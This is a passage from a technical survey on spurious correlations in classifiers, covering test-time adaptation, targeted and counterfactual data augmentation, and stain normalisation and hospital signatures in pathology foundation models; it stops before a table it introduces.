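The ColoredMNIST figures need more care because they cannot come from the original version of the dataset, in which a quarter of the labels are flipped. In that version, an unadapted network scores about 17% in the test environment, and no rule can average more than 75% if the four groups count equally. The figures in the table can still be compared with each other. Removing the shuffling test lowered DualTTA's average from 82.1% to 74.6%, while removing the style test lowered it to 79.2% and removing entropy maximisation lowered it to 80.7%. Most of the benefit from these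 three parts therefore came from the shuffling test, which checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape.

### Choosing settings without labels

The TTAB benchmark by Zhao and colleagues gives a different result for Tent, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.9% to 75.8%. The main reason is probably that they searched over learning rates and numbers of update steps for each method, then used the true test labels to select the best model. They did this to estimate each method's best possible performance, and they call such selection impractical in real use. When they reset the model after every batch, Tent reached only 62.3%, even though they still used the labels for selection.

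Settings also matter a great deal on ordinary corruptions. On photographs with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7% depending on the learning rate and the number of steps. Without target labels, an engineer cannot reliably tell which settings are good.

Only two of the 11 methods in TTAB consistently improved the worst Waterbirds group. T3A reached 77.7% by using confident target examples to update the template for each class in the final layer. Test-time training reached 76.0% by continuing to train the network on a task that needs no labels, such as predicting how an image has been rotated. This method requires the network to have learned the same task during its original training.

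On ColoredMNIST, the unadapted model scored 14.4% and the best adaptation method scored 32.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Measuring entropy cannot detect this failure, because reversing every prediction of a two-class model leaves its entropy unchanged. A model with 14% accuracy therefore has the same entropy loss as its reverse, which has 86% accuracy. This is an instance of the general limit on what can be learned from unlabelled inputs.

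Even with fixed settings, accuracy can vary by chance. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. They call this underspecification, meaning that many different models satisfy the objective about equally well. The model's confidence after adaptation is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

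Their remedy adapts several copies of the normalisation parameters at once, adds a term that keeps the copies different, and averages their predictions. With one image at a time, a ResNet-50 using the best version averaged 46.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 44.4% using DeYO. Averaging without the added term also helped. Averaging makes the result more stable, but if the starting model relies on a spurious cue, all the copies may keep relying on it.

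*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods for adapting CLIP, a large pretrained model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Some methods update parameters, others store information about earlier test images, and others only combine predictions from several altered copies of the current image. The table gives the best method of each type on two kinds of shift. One kind, natural shifts, includes sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs.

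| What changes | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CLIP without adaptation) | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| Parameters | 63.0% (TPS) | 30.9% (BATCLIP) |
| Stored information | 62.5% (DoTA) | 29.8% (ECALP) |
| Only the combination of predictions | 60.9% (ZERO) | 27.1% (CALIP) |

No method was best on both natural shifts and corruptions. ZERO, for example, gained 3.7 points on natural shifts but lost 2.6 on corruptions. More optimisation also had limited benefit. For one method that updates parameters, going from one step to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Using more altered copies of each image gave a similar gain with a single step.

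The benchmark covers natural shifts, fine-grained categories, corruptions and changes in the order of classes, but not spurious correlations. Its results therefore support adaptation for several common shifts, but it does not test whether any method makes CLIP rely less on a spurious cue.

### Removing directions that vary under augmentation

DeYO chooses which images to learn from, but its early predictions still depend on the original features. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, remove part of the embedding directly. Their method, TACT, has five steps:

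1. Make many altered copies of a test input, changing properties that should not affect the label.
2. Compute the embedding of each copy and of the original.
3. Find the directions along which these embeddings vary most, using principal component analysis. Call the top m directions e₁, …, e_m.
4. Remove those directions from the original embedding z, which gives ẑ = z − Σ (z·eᵢ)eᵢ. Do the same to the template for each class.
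5. Choose the class whose template, averaged over the batches so far, has the largest dot product with ẑ.

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the bird and one for the background, and the model adds them, predicting "waterbird" if the sum is positive. A waterbird on land has the embedding (0.4, −1.5), so the model scores it −1.1 and predicts "landbird". If the altered copies differ only in background, their embeddings vary most along the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0.4, 0), and the prediction becomes "waterbird". The correction works because the background caused the error and the bird coordinate favoured the right class. If the model had never learned to recognise the bird, removing the background would leave no useful feature for the prediction.

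TACT relies on strong assumptions. The alterations must preserve the stable features and vary the spurious ones, so someone must know in advance which is which. Liu and colleagues note that standard image augmentations change colour, which is useful for recognising a strawberry. The stable and spurious features must also lie along roughly perpendicular directions in the embedding, or removing the spurious ones will damage the stable ones. Liu and colleagues used target labels to choose the number of copies and the number of directions to remove, so an engineer without labels should expect worse results.

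The method works best when the cue is known. In CivilComments, where the cue is a mention of a demographic group, the method added short sentences mentioning such groups to each comment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.4% to 71.8%, while Tent left it at 55.4%. SHOT, which retrains the feature extractor so that predictions are confident and spread across the classes, reduced it to 13.9%. One likely reason is that most comments are not toxic, so a method that pushes predictions towards a more even split will mislabel many of them.

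If mentions of a group affect the embedding only along the removed directions, removing those directions would be a repair, because the prediction would no longer depend on the mentions, whatever their correlation with toxicity. The gains were much smaller on two image collections, where the source of the shift was unknown and Liu and colleagues used general-purpose augmentations. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 43.6% on ImageNet-Rendition and from 63.0% to 63.3% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs.

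## Augmenting the training data

Data augmentation alters training inputs but keeps their original labels, which assumes that the alterations don't change the correct label. It reduces a classifier's dependence on a spurious feature only if it varies that feature independently of the label.

### Varying the cue independently of the label

In the two-bit ColoredMNIST, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time, and in the source the colour agrees with it 90% of the time. Rotating the digits slightly doesn't change either rate, so the colour remains the better predictor. Recolouring every image at random lowers the colour's agreement to 50%. The best rule on the augmented data uses only the digit and is 75% accurate in any target.

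Engineers often keep the original images as well. If each image appears once in its original colour and once in a random one, the colour still agrees with the label 70% of the time. The most accurate rule is now to predict the label from the digit, but the model's confidence still depends on the colour. For a digit value of 1, p(y=1) is 0.88 with one colour and 0.56 with the other.

Varying a feature does not help if the feature still correlates with the label. For example, if engineers swapped backgrounds only among the waterbird images in the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds would still be on water.

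In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) describe augmentation as a way to simulate an intervention. Ideally, altering the image gives the same result as changing the scene and photographing it again. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that when this holds, augmentation can remove a spurious link between domain and label using only observational data.

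### Generic, domain-invariant and targeted augmentation

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, ask which features an augmentation should vary. A domain here is a single camera, hospital or microphone, and the source and target domains come from the same population. Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they predict the label across that population and whether they vary between domains.

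| Feature | Predicts the label? | Varies between domains? | Example in wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | No | The animal |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Robust, domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | The habitat |
| Spurious, domain-dependent | No | Yes | Two trees in the background or three |

The number of trees can still predict the species in the training data. If only a few cameras supply the images, a camera with three trees in view may happen to record mostly one species.

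Generic augmentation, such as flipping images, varies only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including robust features such as habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious features that vary between domains and keeps the robust ones.

Gao and colleagues compared the three in a linear model. Each domain has a list of hidden attributes, some robust and some spurious, drawn at random with variance τ². The inputs contain these attributes plus noise of variance σ². The outcome depends on the object features and, through weights β, on the robust attributes. With few domains, a model can use the spurious attributes to recognise each domain and recall its robust attributes, but this fails in a new domain.

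Let γ² = τ²/σ², and let

A = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²)

This is the extra error, compared with the best possible model, from ignoring every domain-dependent feature. For D training domains, p domain-dependent features and unlimited examples from each domain, the expected extra error is:

- at least A · (1 − D/p) with no augmentation or generic augmentation, if D is smaller than p
- exactly A with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are
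- at most A times a quantity that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough compared with the number of robust features

The simulations used 5 robust and 500 spurious domain-dependent features, with γ² = 10. For 200 domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least 60% of A without augmentation and at most about 6% of A with targeted augmentation. Generic augmentation does not help here because more variety within a domain does not show which features would differ in another. It did help in simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples.

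### Three datasets, and the value of habitat

Gao and colleagues then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets. The table compares each one with the best of the other methods they tested. The Camelyon17 figures are accuracies, and the others are macro F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases and give every species equal weight.

| Dataset | Label, domain | Targeted augmentation | Best other method | Targeted |
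|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species, camera | Paste the animal onto a background from a camera that also recorded its species | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls | Bird species, microphone | Paste the call onto a recording from the same region and vary the sound level | 31.8 | 37.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour, hospital | Vary the stain colours | 75.3 | 90.5 |

The gains range from 3.2 to 15.2 points. On iWildCam, better source performance does not explain the whole gain, because the targeted augmentation raised target performance above what the usual relationship between the two predicts. Models trained with generic augmentations still followed that relationship. The gains were smaller for CLIP, the large pretrained model, at 2.0 points on iWildCam and 1.1 on Camelyon17, where it already scored 96.0% without augmentation.

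The habitat matters because it limits which species are plausible. A wild elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest, and when an animal is blurred or partly hidden, the background may be the best evidence of its species. To measure how much the habitat helps, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from all the cameras and bird calls onto recordings from all regions.

| Training | iWildCam, new cameras | BirdCalls, new microphones |
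|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background or region | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Matching background or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Pasting without regard to habitat scored 1.8 points lower on iWildCam and 4.1 points lower on BirdCalls than pasting that took habitat into account. It still did much better than no augmentation and accounted for more than half of the total gain on both datasets. The linear model therefore overestimates the harm of randomising too much, at least for these tasks.

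Targeted augmentation that keeps the habitat can repair the model's dependence on incidental background details while deliberately preserving its dependence on habitat. Relying on habitat helps when new cameras record the same species in the same habitats, but the model could fail on an elephant in a zoo.

Cutting out an animal requires a mask that marks its outline. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) replaces hand-made masks with a small learned detector. On synthetic images of four vehicle types in four settings, most standard methods failed almost completely, while this method performed nearly as well as one that used the true masks.

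### Mixing frequencies and pixels

Designing a targeted augmentation requires knowledge of the dataset. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, propose a single procedure for all datasets. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave and largely determine the image's overall style. The phases give the waves' positions and preserve most of the shapes.

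The method takes a labelled source image and a second image from another domain, then makes an altered copy in three steps:

1. Replace part of the source image's amplitudes with a mixture of the two images' amplitudes, and keep the source image's phases.
2. Separately, blend the two images pixel by pixel.
3. Blend the results of steps 1 and 2, and keep the source label.

The network first learns from unlabelled source and target images. The ablation shows how much each part contributes to performance in new domains. Galaxy10 contains galaxy images from two telescopes.

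| Training after the unlabelled stage | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 50.5 |
| Frequencies only | 34.2 | 95.3 | 35.1 | 58.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3 | 38.3 | 62.3 |

The full method roughly matches the hand-designed augmentation of Gao and colleagues on iWildCam and BirdCalls. It does better on Camelyon17, but this network also does better there without any mixing, so much of the advantage comes from the unlabelled target images. Blending pixels alone seriously hurt performance on Camelyon17, perhaps because it obscured the shapes of the cells.

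Wang and colleagues also measured how easily a network could distinguish groups of iWildCam images. Augmentation raised the network's error from 0.7% to 21.2% when the groups showed the same species at different cameras, but only from 2.1% to 5.1% when both species and camera differed. The augmentation therefore hid much of the difference between cameras while keeping most of the difference between species.

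The augmentation still has to suit the shift. Performance in the new domain varied considerably with the two blending ratios, while source performance hardly changed, so good ratios cannot be identified from source data. On Waterbirds, forests and lakes differ in shape as well as style, so mixing amplitudes would probably leave part of the background cue in place.

### Counterfactual text

For text, researchers often edit examples so that the label changes. In counterfactually augmented data, people edit an example just enough to make a different label correct. The unchanged words then appear with both labels and stop predicting either.

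Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show how counterfactual augmentation can go wrong. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second can turn a consequence into a contradiction. A model trained only on such edits may learn to check the verb and ignore the number of children, so it would miss a contradiction in which "two" becomes "three".

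In their linear example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable features are normally distributed with mean y·μᵣ, and the spurious features with mean y·μₛ. All variances are 1, and both μᵣ and μₛ have length 1. A linear model fitted to these data by least squares uses both kinds of feature.

An ideal edit adds −2y·μᵣ to the stable features, which moves them to the other class, and reverses the label. It leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined data, the spurious features are equally common with both labels, so their weight falls to zero and the model uses only the stable features.

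Suppose people edit only some of the stable features. The unedited ones also appear equally often with both labels, so their weight falls to zero. Let m be the share of ‖μᵣ‖² from the edited features. However the spurious features change, the model's accuracy is Φ(√m), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

| Training data | Source | Target, spurious features uninformative | Target, spurious features reversed |
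|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to all stable features | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits with m = 0.75 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Edits with m = 0.25 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

When the spurious features carry no information in the target, incomplete edits are worse than no edits if m is below 0.5. (Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.767 for squared error, but their definitions lead to 0.5 for that measure too.) When the spurious features reverse, even edits with m = 0.25 help. Incomplete edits therefore remove the dependence on the spurious features, but they also discard useful information.

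Joshi and He tested this on natural language inference with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. One training set had 1,400 ordinary examples, and each of the others had 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The table gives accuracy on test examples made with three types of edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
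| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with inserted words improved accuracy on that type of edit but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, transferred better to other types of edit. Transfer was also better on a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

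Adding more types of edit without enlarging the training set improved accuracy on MultiNLI, which has more varied text. Adding more edited examples was less useful. Edited data worked better than the same amount of ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, probably because people kept making the same kinds of edit.

The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, the link between negation words and the contradiction label, because people often write a contradiction by adding "not". On test examples where a negation word was misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

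*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) instead starts by finding word pairs that predict a label too well, then has a language model write examples in which the same pair appears with a different label. *CoBA* (2025) also uses a language model, but breaks each text into short statements and aims to counter several biases at once.

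### Rewriting a known spurious attribute

The alternative is to change the spurious attribute, such as the background of a photograph, and keep the label. This avoids editing every stable feature, but someone must know which attribute is spurious. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a classifier that reads diagnoses from clinical notes. If hospitals differ in both writing style and how common a condition is, the classifier may rely on the notes' formatting. Ideally, its prediction would stay the same if another hospital had recorded the same diagnosis.

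Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, put this idea into practice. For clinical notes, the spurious attribute is the caregiver who wrote them. To estimate how another caregiver would have written a patient's discharge summary, the method:

1. finds a patient with similar medications and test results, the same earlier caregiver and a discharge summary by the other caregiver
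2. measures how that patient's notes changed between the earlier note and the summary, using numerical representations from a language model
3. adds this change to the first patient's earlier note and keeps the first patient's label

This augmentation method assumes that a change of caregiver affects the notes of similar patients in the same way. On notes from other hospitals, it raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

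Feder and colleagues selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the rating in the training data but not in the test data. They then prompted a language model to rewrite each training review in the style of similar reviews that differed in whether they mentioned food.

| Training | Accuracy without the spurious correlation in training | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 64% |
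| Reweighted examples | 84% | 68% |
| Extra reviews from a language model | 80% | 62% |
| Rewritten reviews | 84% | 75% |

Adding reviews without a specified change made the classifier worse, so the benefit came from varying the right attribute rather than from more text. Rewriting can create new examples that break the correlation, while reweighting relies on the few real ones. In simulations, rewriting kept its advantage even when the edits changed the spurious attribute much less than they should have.

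### Several cues at once

Real images contain many cues, and an augmentation that varies one leaves the others in place. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of training images. According to *GRIT* (2025), only 10 of the 4,000 training images for each label have both a background and an object that don't match it.

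The table gives accuracy on data like the training data, followed by the drop in percentage points when one or both cues are misleading. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels. CF+F edits the cues directly.

| Training | Source accuracy | Drop, background | Drop, object | Drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
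| CF+F | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix more than halved the accuracy drop from a misleading object but almost tripled the drop from a misleading background. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Methods that use labels for only one cue showed the same pattern. CF+F is much weaker evidence of it, because a few of the 250 relevant test images could account for the rise from 15.3 to 16.0.

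They report a similar effect on ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark. Augmentation that changes textures made the classifier depend less on texture. But after it, adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which suggests more reliance on the watermark. The six-point difference is only three images, because this class has 50 validation images.

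Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each augmentation and a classifier that sets each layer's weight. It reduced all three drops on UrbanCars, but someone must first list the cues.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, retested the effect and explained it with a linear model. Each cue has a strength. The model adds the strengths of the cues that favour the right label, subtracts the others, and predicts correctly if the total is positive. For example, the bird might have strength 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4.

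| Misleading cue | No augmentation | Background randomised | Watermark randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Background only | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Both | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Randomising the background makes the model fail when only the watermark is misleading, because the bird and background together outweighed the watermark but the bird alone does not. The lowest total still rises, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model randomising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. It is not always necessary to randomise every cue. Randomising the watermark is enough here, because the bird outweighs the background.

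The same pattern appeared in photographs. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds, with the background matching the label in 95% of training images and the watermark matching it in 90%. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. These losses were much smaller than the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised and to 98.2% with both randomised.

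Losses in accuracy can be larger when there are more cues. In small photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Worst-group accuracy alone would not show such losses, so Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group.

Bad edits can undo the benefit of augmentation. Alavi randomised only the background and let 5% of the edits swap the bird for one of the other class without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the swapped images, the bird contradicts the label but the watermark usually matches it, so training favours the watermark.

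Edits from generative models rarely damaged the object, but across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, generated edits raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact background swaps raised it to 93.5%.

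## Tissue slides from different hospitals

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue coloured with two dyes. The same tissue looks different when another hospital prepares and scans it, so engineers often recolour the images before a classifier processes them. Recolouring usually raises accuracy at a new hospital. But classifiers can still identify the hospital afterwards, and they can do worse than guessing if the link between hospital and disease in the training data reverses in new data.

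### How a hospital becomes a cue

Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most other tissue pink. The exact colours depend on how a laboratory fixes, cuts and stains the tissue, and on its scanner. Preparation and scanning leave a hospital signature, a set of image properties that reveal where a slide came from. Some of these properties, such as a pinker stain, are easier to see than others, such as slight differences in sharpness or image compression.

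The signature becomes a spurious feature when the proportion of diseased tissue differs between hospitals. Suppose a cancer centre contributes 900 tumour patches and 100 normal ones, and a general hospital contributes the reverse. The signature then predicts the correct label for 90% of patches, but the link can disappear or reverse when the mix of patients changes. If the tissue in the patch determines the label, this change is covariate shift.

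Many classifiers now build on pathology foundation models, large networks trained on unlabelled slides. These models turn each patch into an embedding, and engineers train a small classifier on the embeddings. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues tested nine such models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) and found that all of them still encoded the signature, despite having been trained on slides from many hospitals. On CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, a linear classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings almost perfectly.

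### The Robustness Index

A signature does less harm if the embeddings depend more on the tissue than on the hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared the two influences in ten foundation models. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types, each from a different organ, and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, then calculated

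Robustness Index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, Virchow 0.93 and Virchow2 1.2. Virchow2 was the only model above 1, so in the other nine a patch's neighbours matched its centre more often than its cancer type.

In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, patches also clustered more clearly by centre than by cancer type. A linear classifier identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. The centre also contributed to errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier built on Phikon-v2 confused breast and colon cancer, the closest neighbours with the wrong label came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

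Neighbours that match both cancer type and centre add equally to both counts, which pulls the ratio towards 1. PathoROB, a later benchmark covering 34 medical centres, therefore uses a different formula:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same class from other centres, and OS is the number of neighbours of other classes from the same centre. Suppose a patch has 20 neighbours that match on both class and centre, 15 that match only on class, 5 that match only on centre and 10 that match on neither. The original index is (20 + 15)/(20 + 5) = 1.4, and the newer one is 15/(15 + 5) = 0.75.

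In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) calculated the newer index for 20 models on lymph-node slides. Scores ranged from 0.01 for Phikon to 0.84 for GenBio-PathFM. They caution that the calculation leaves out patches without any SO or OS neighbours. Only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so the scores are based on different subsets of the data.

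### What stain normalisation does to a pixel

Stain normalisation, a much simpler form of input adaptation than diffusion-based rewriting, recolours each image to match a reference. Two older methods are still common. Reinhard normalisation adjusts the mean and spread of each colour channel to match the reference. Macenko normalisation estimates how much of each dye is present, in three steps:

1. Convert each colour channel's brightness I to optical density, −log(I/I₀), where I₀ is the brightness without tissue. Optical density is proportional to the amount of dye.
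2. Find the characteristic colours of the two dyes in the image, and express each pixel as an amount of haematoxylin plus an amount of eosin.
3. Rescale the two amounts to match the reference, combine them using the reference's dye colours, and convert back to brightness.

If a pixel lets through 25% of the red light, its optical density in red is 1.39. Halving the amount of dye halves the optical density to 0.69, so the pixel lets through 50%.

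These operations change colour but do not correct differences in sharpness or in how the tissue was cut. They can also remove useful information. A patch full of tumour cells may be darker because it contains more nuclei, and matching its mean colour to a reference makes it lighter.

### Tests of whether the signature is gone

Kömen and colleagues repeated their hospital test after both kinds of normalisation. For most models, a linear classifier still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy on CAMELYON16 and over 80% on lung slides from five sites. Normalisation had a larger effect on simpler classifiers that compare distances between embeddings. They infer that normalisation reduces the dominant part of the hospital signature but leaves subtler parts in place.

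They also tested whether the remaining signature affects diagnosis. They trained classifiers to recognise tumour on 30,000 patches, half of them tumour, and varied the share of tumour patches from the first hospital between 50% and 100%. In the test set, all tumour patches came from the second hospital and all normal patches from the first. Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training but below 50% when all the tumour patches used in training came from the first hospital. Normalisation helped when the training data were unbalanced, but accuracy in this most extreme case stayed below chance.

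Newer models fail in the same way. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of foundation models, measuring AUC, the probability that a random tumour patch scores higher than a random normal one. When the link between hospital and label was complete in training and reversed in the test, the models' AUC fell to nearly zero, so they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Macenko normalisation helped but did not solve the problem, and several models' AUC stayed near zero after Reinhard normalisation.

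An ordinary test at a new hospital would have missed this failure. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained on slides from one CAMELYON16 hospital and tested on slides from the other, six of these foundation models had AUCs between 0.980 and 0.993, and Macenko normalisation changed the AUCs by less than 0.005. If all the training data come from one hospital, the signature is the same for tumour and normal tissue, so the classifier cannot learn it as a shortcut.

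In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) use stain normalisation methods to test models instead of correcting images. Their protocol separates the dyes in each test slide and recombines them to imitate four real staining conditions: weak staining, strong staining, dye colours that are more alike, and dye colours that are less alike. They applied it to 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, in bowel cancer slides from 738 patients. Each model's AUC varied across the original and simulated stains, by 0.007 for the most stable model and 0.079 for the least. Models with a higher AUC varied only slightly less (correlation −0.22).

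The protocol keeps the tissue fixed, so the changes must come from the stain. But the simulated stain is unrelated to the label, like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a small change in AUC does not mean that a model would still perform well if the link between stain and disease were reversed.

### SemaNorm

In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) tried to normalise stains without damaging the tissue's appearance. They distorted the colours of training patches and taught a small network to restore the originals. Two further terms in the loss penalised changes to a patch's embedding in a foundation model and to a map of its cell nuclei.

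The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the unseen fifth hospital in Camelyon17, after training on images normalised the same way. It also shows how well each method preserved nuclei in bowel tissue, and the similarity between embeddings before and after normalisation, where 1 means no change in direction. The embeddings come from UNI, which was not used to train SemaNorm.

| Normalisation | Accuracy, unseen hospital | Nuclei matched | Embedding similarity |
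|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | – | – |
| Reinhard | 83.2% | 84% | 0.931 |
| Macenko | 85.7% | 88% | 0.952 |
| SemaNorm | 91.6% | 94% | 0.988 |

All three methods improved accuracy. SemaNorm's result is close to the 90.5% that targeted colour augmentation achieved in a different set-up. Because conventional normalisation shifts the embeddings more, Chattoraj and colleagues conclude that it may alter an image's tissue content as well as its colour.

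The embedding result is ambiguous, however, because an embedding that contains a hospital signature should change when the signature is removed, and a program that left every image unchanged would score a perfect 1. The loss of matched nuclei is better evidence of damage. The accuracy test introduces a new stain but does not reverse a learned link between hospital and disease, so Chattoraj and colleagues' results do not establish that SemaNorm would maintain accuracy under such a reversal.

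### Correcting the embeddings

Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead of the pixels. According to *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology*, its purpose is to remove technical differences between groups of samples while keeping biological ones. ComBat and Harmony, two well-known methods, come from fields such as genetics, where the data are tables of measurements.

A simple form of correction subtracts each hospital's average embedding from the embeddings of its patches. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue, and each hospital adds its own constant. If both hospitals have the same proportion of tumour patches, subtraction removes the constants and keeps the difference between tumour and normal. But if one hospital supplies only tumour and the other only normal tissue, every patch becomes 0 on that coordinate, so the correction removes the disease signal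 along with the hospital signature.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that any later correction can remove the signature without bias, because patients and their disease risks also differ between centres. Partial correction can still help, though. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho (2026) transformed the embeddings of eight foundation models. This raised the Robustness Index of all eight and made the hospital harder to predict on average, and average accuracy in classifying tissue types rose to more than 96%.

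### Fine-tuning on matched scans

Another approach is to train the foundation model itself to give the same tissue the same embedding under different stains. In *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a small network. They simulated different stains by multiplying the amount of each dye by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. They then trained a classifier to find dividing cells in images from one scanner and tested it on images from two others. The average F1 score was 0.37 without normalisation, 0.48 with Macenko and 0.63 with their method.

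Simulated stains do not reproduce differences between scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) therefore uses real scans of matching tissue in its method, SPECTRA. The scans come from PLISM, a dataset with 46 tissue types, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Scans of the same stain on different scanners show the same slice, while scans of different stains show neighbouring slices.

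SPECTRA trains small added components amounting to less than 5% of the model's parameters. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. Compute embeddings for all 1,800 patches.
3. For each patch, compare its embedding with all 900 from the other combination. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between patch i and candidate j.
4. Reduce −log(exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)), where sᵢᵢ is the similarity to the matching patch and τ is 0.07. (The full method also gives some non-matching patches different weights.)

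The loss is small when the matching patch is much more similar than the other 899. All 900 candidates share one stain and scanner, so the signature cannot help the model pick the right one, and it has to use the tissue.

The table covers four of the seven models. The second column gives the newer Robustness Index, averaged over three datasets. The third gives how often a patch's match was the most similar of 256 patches with a different stain, using stains and scanners left out of training. The last gives the average AUC on 38 slide-classification tasks.

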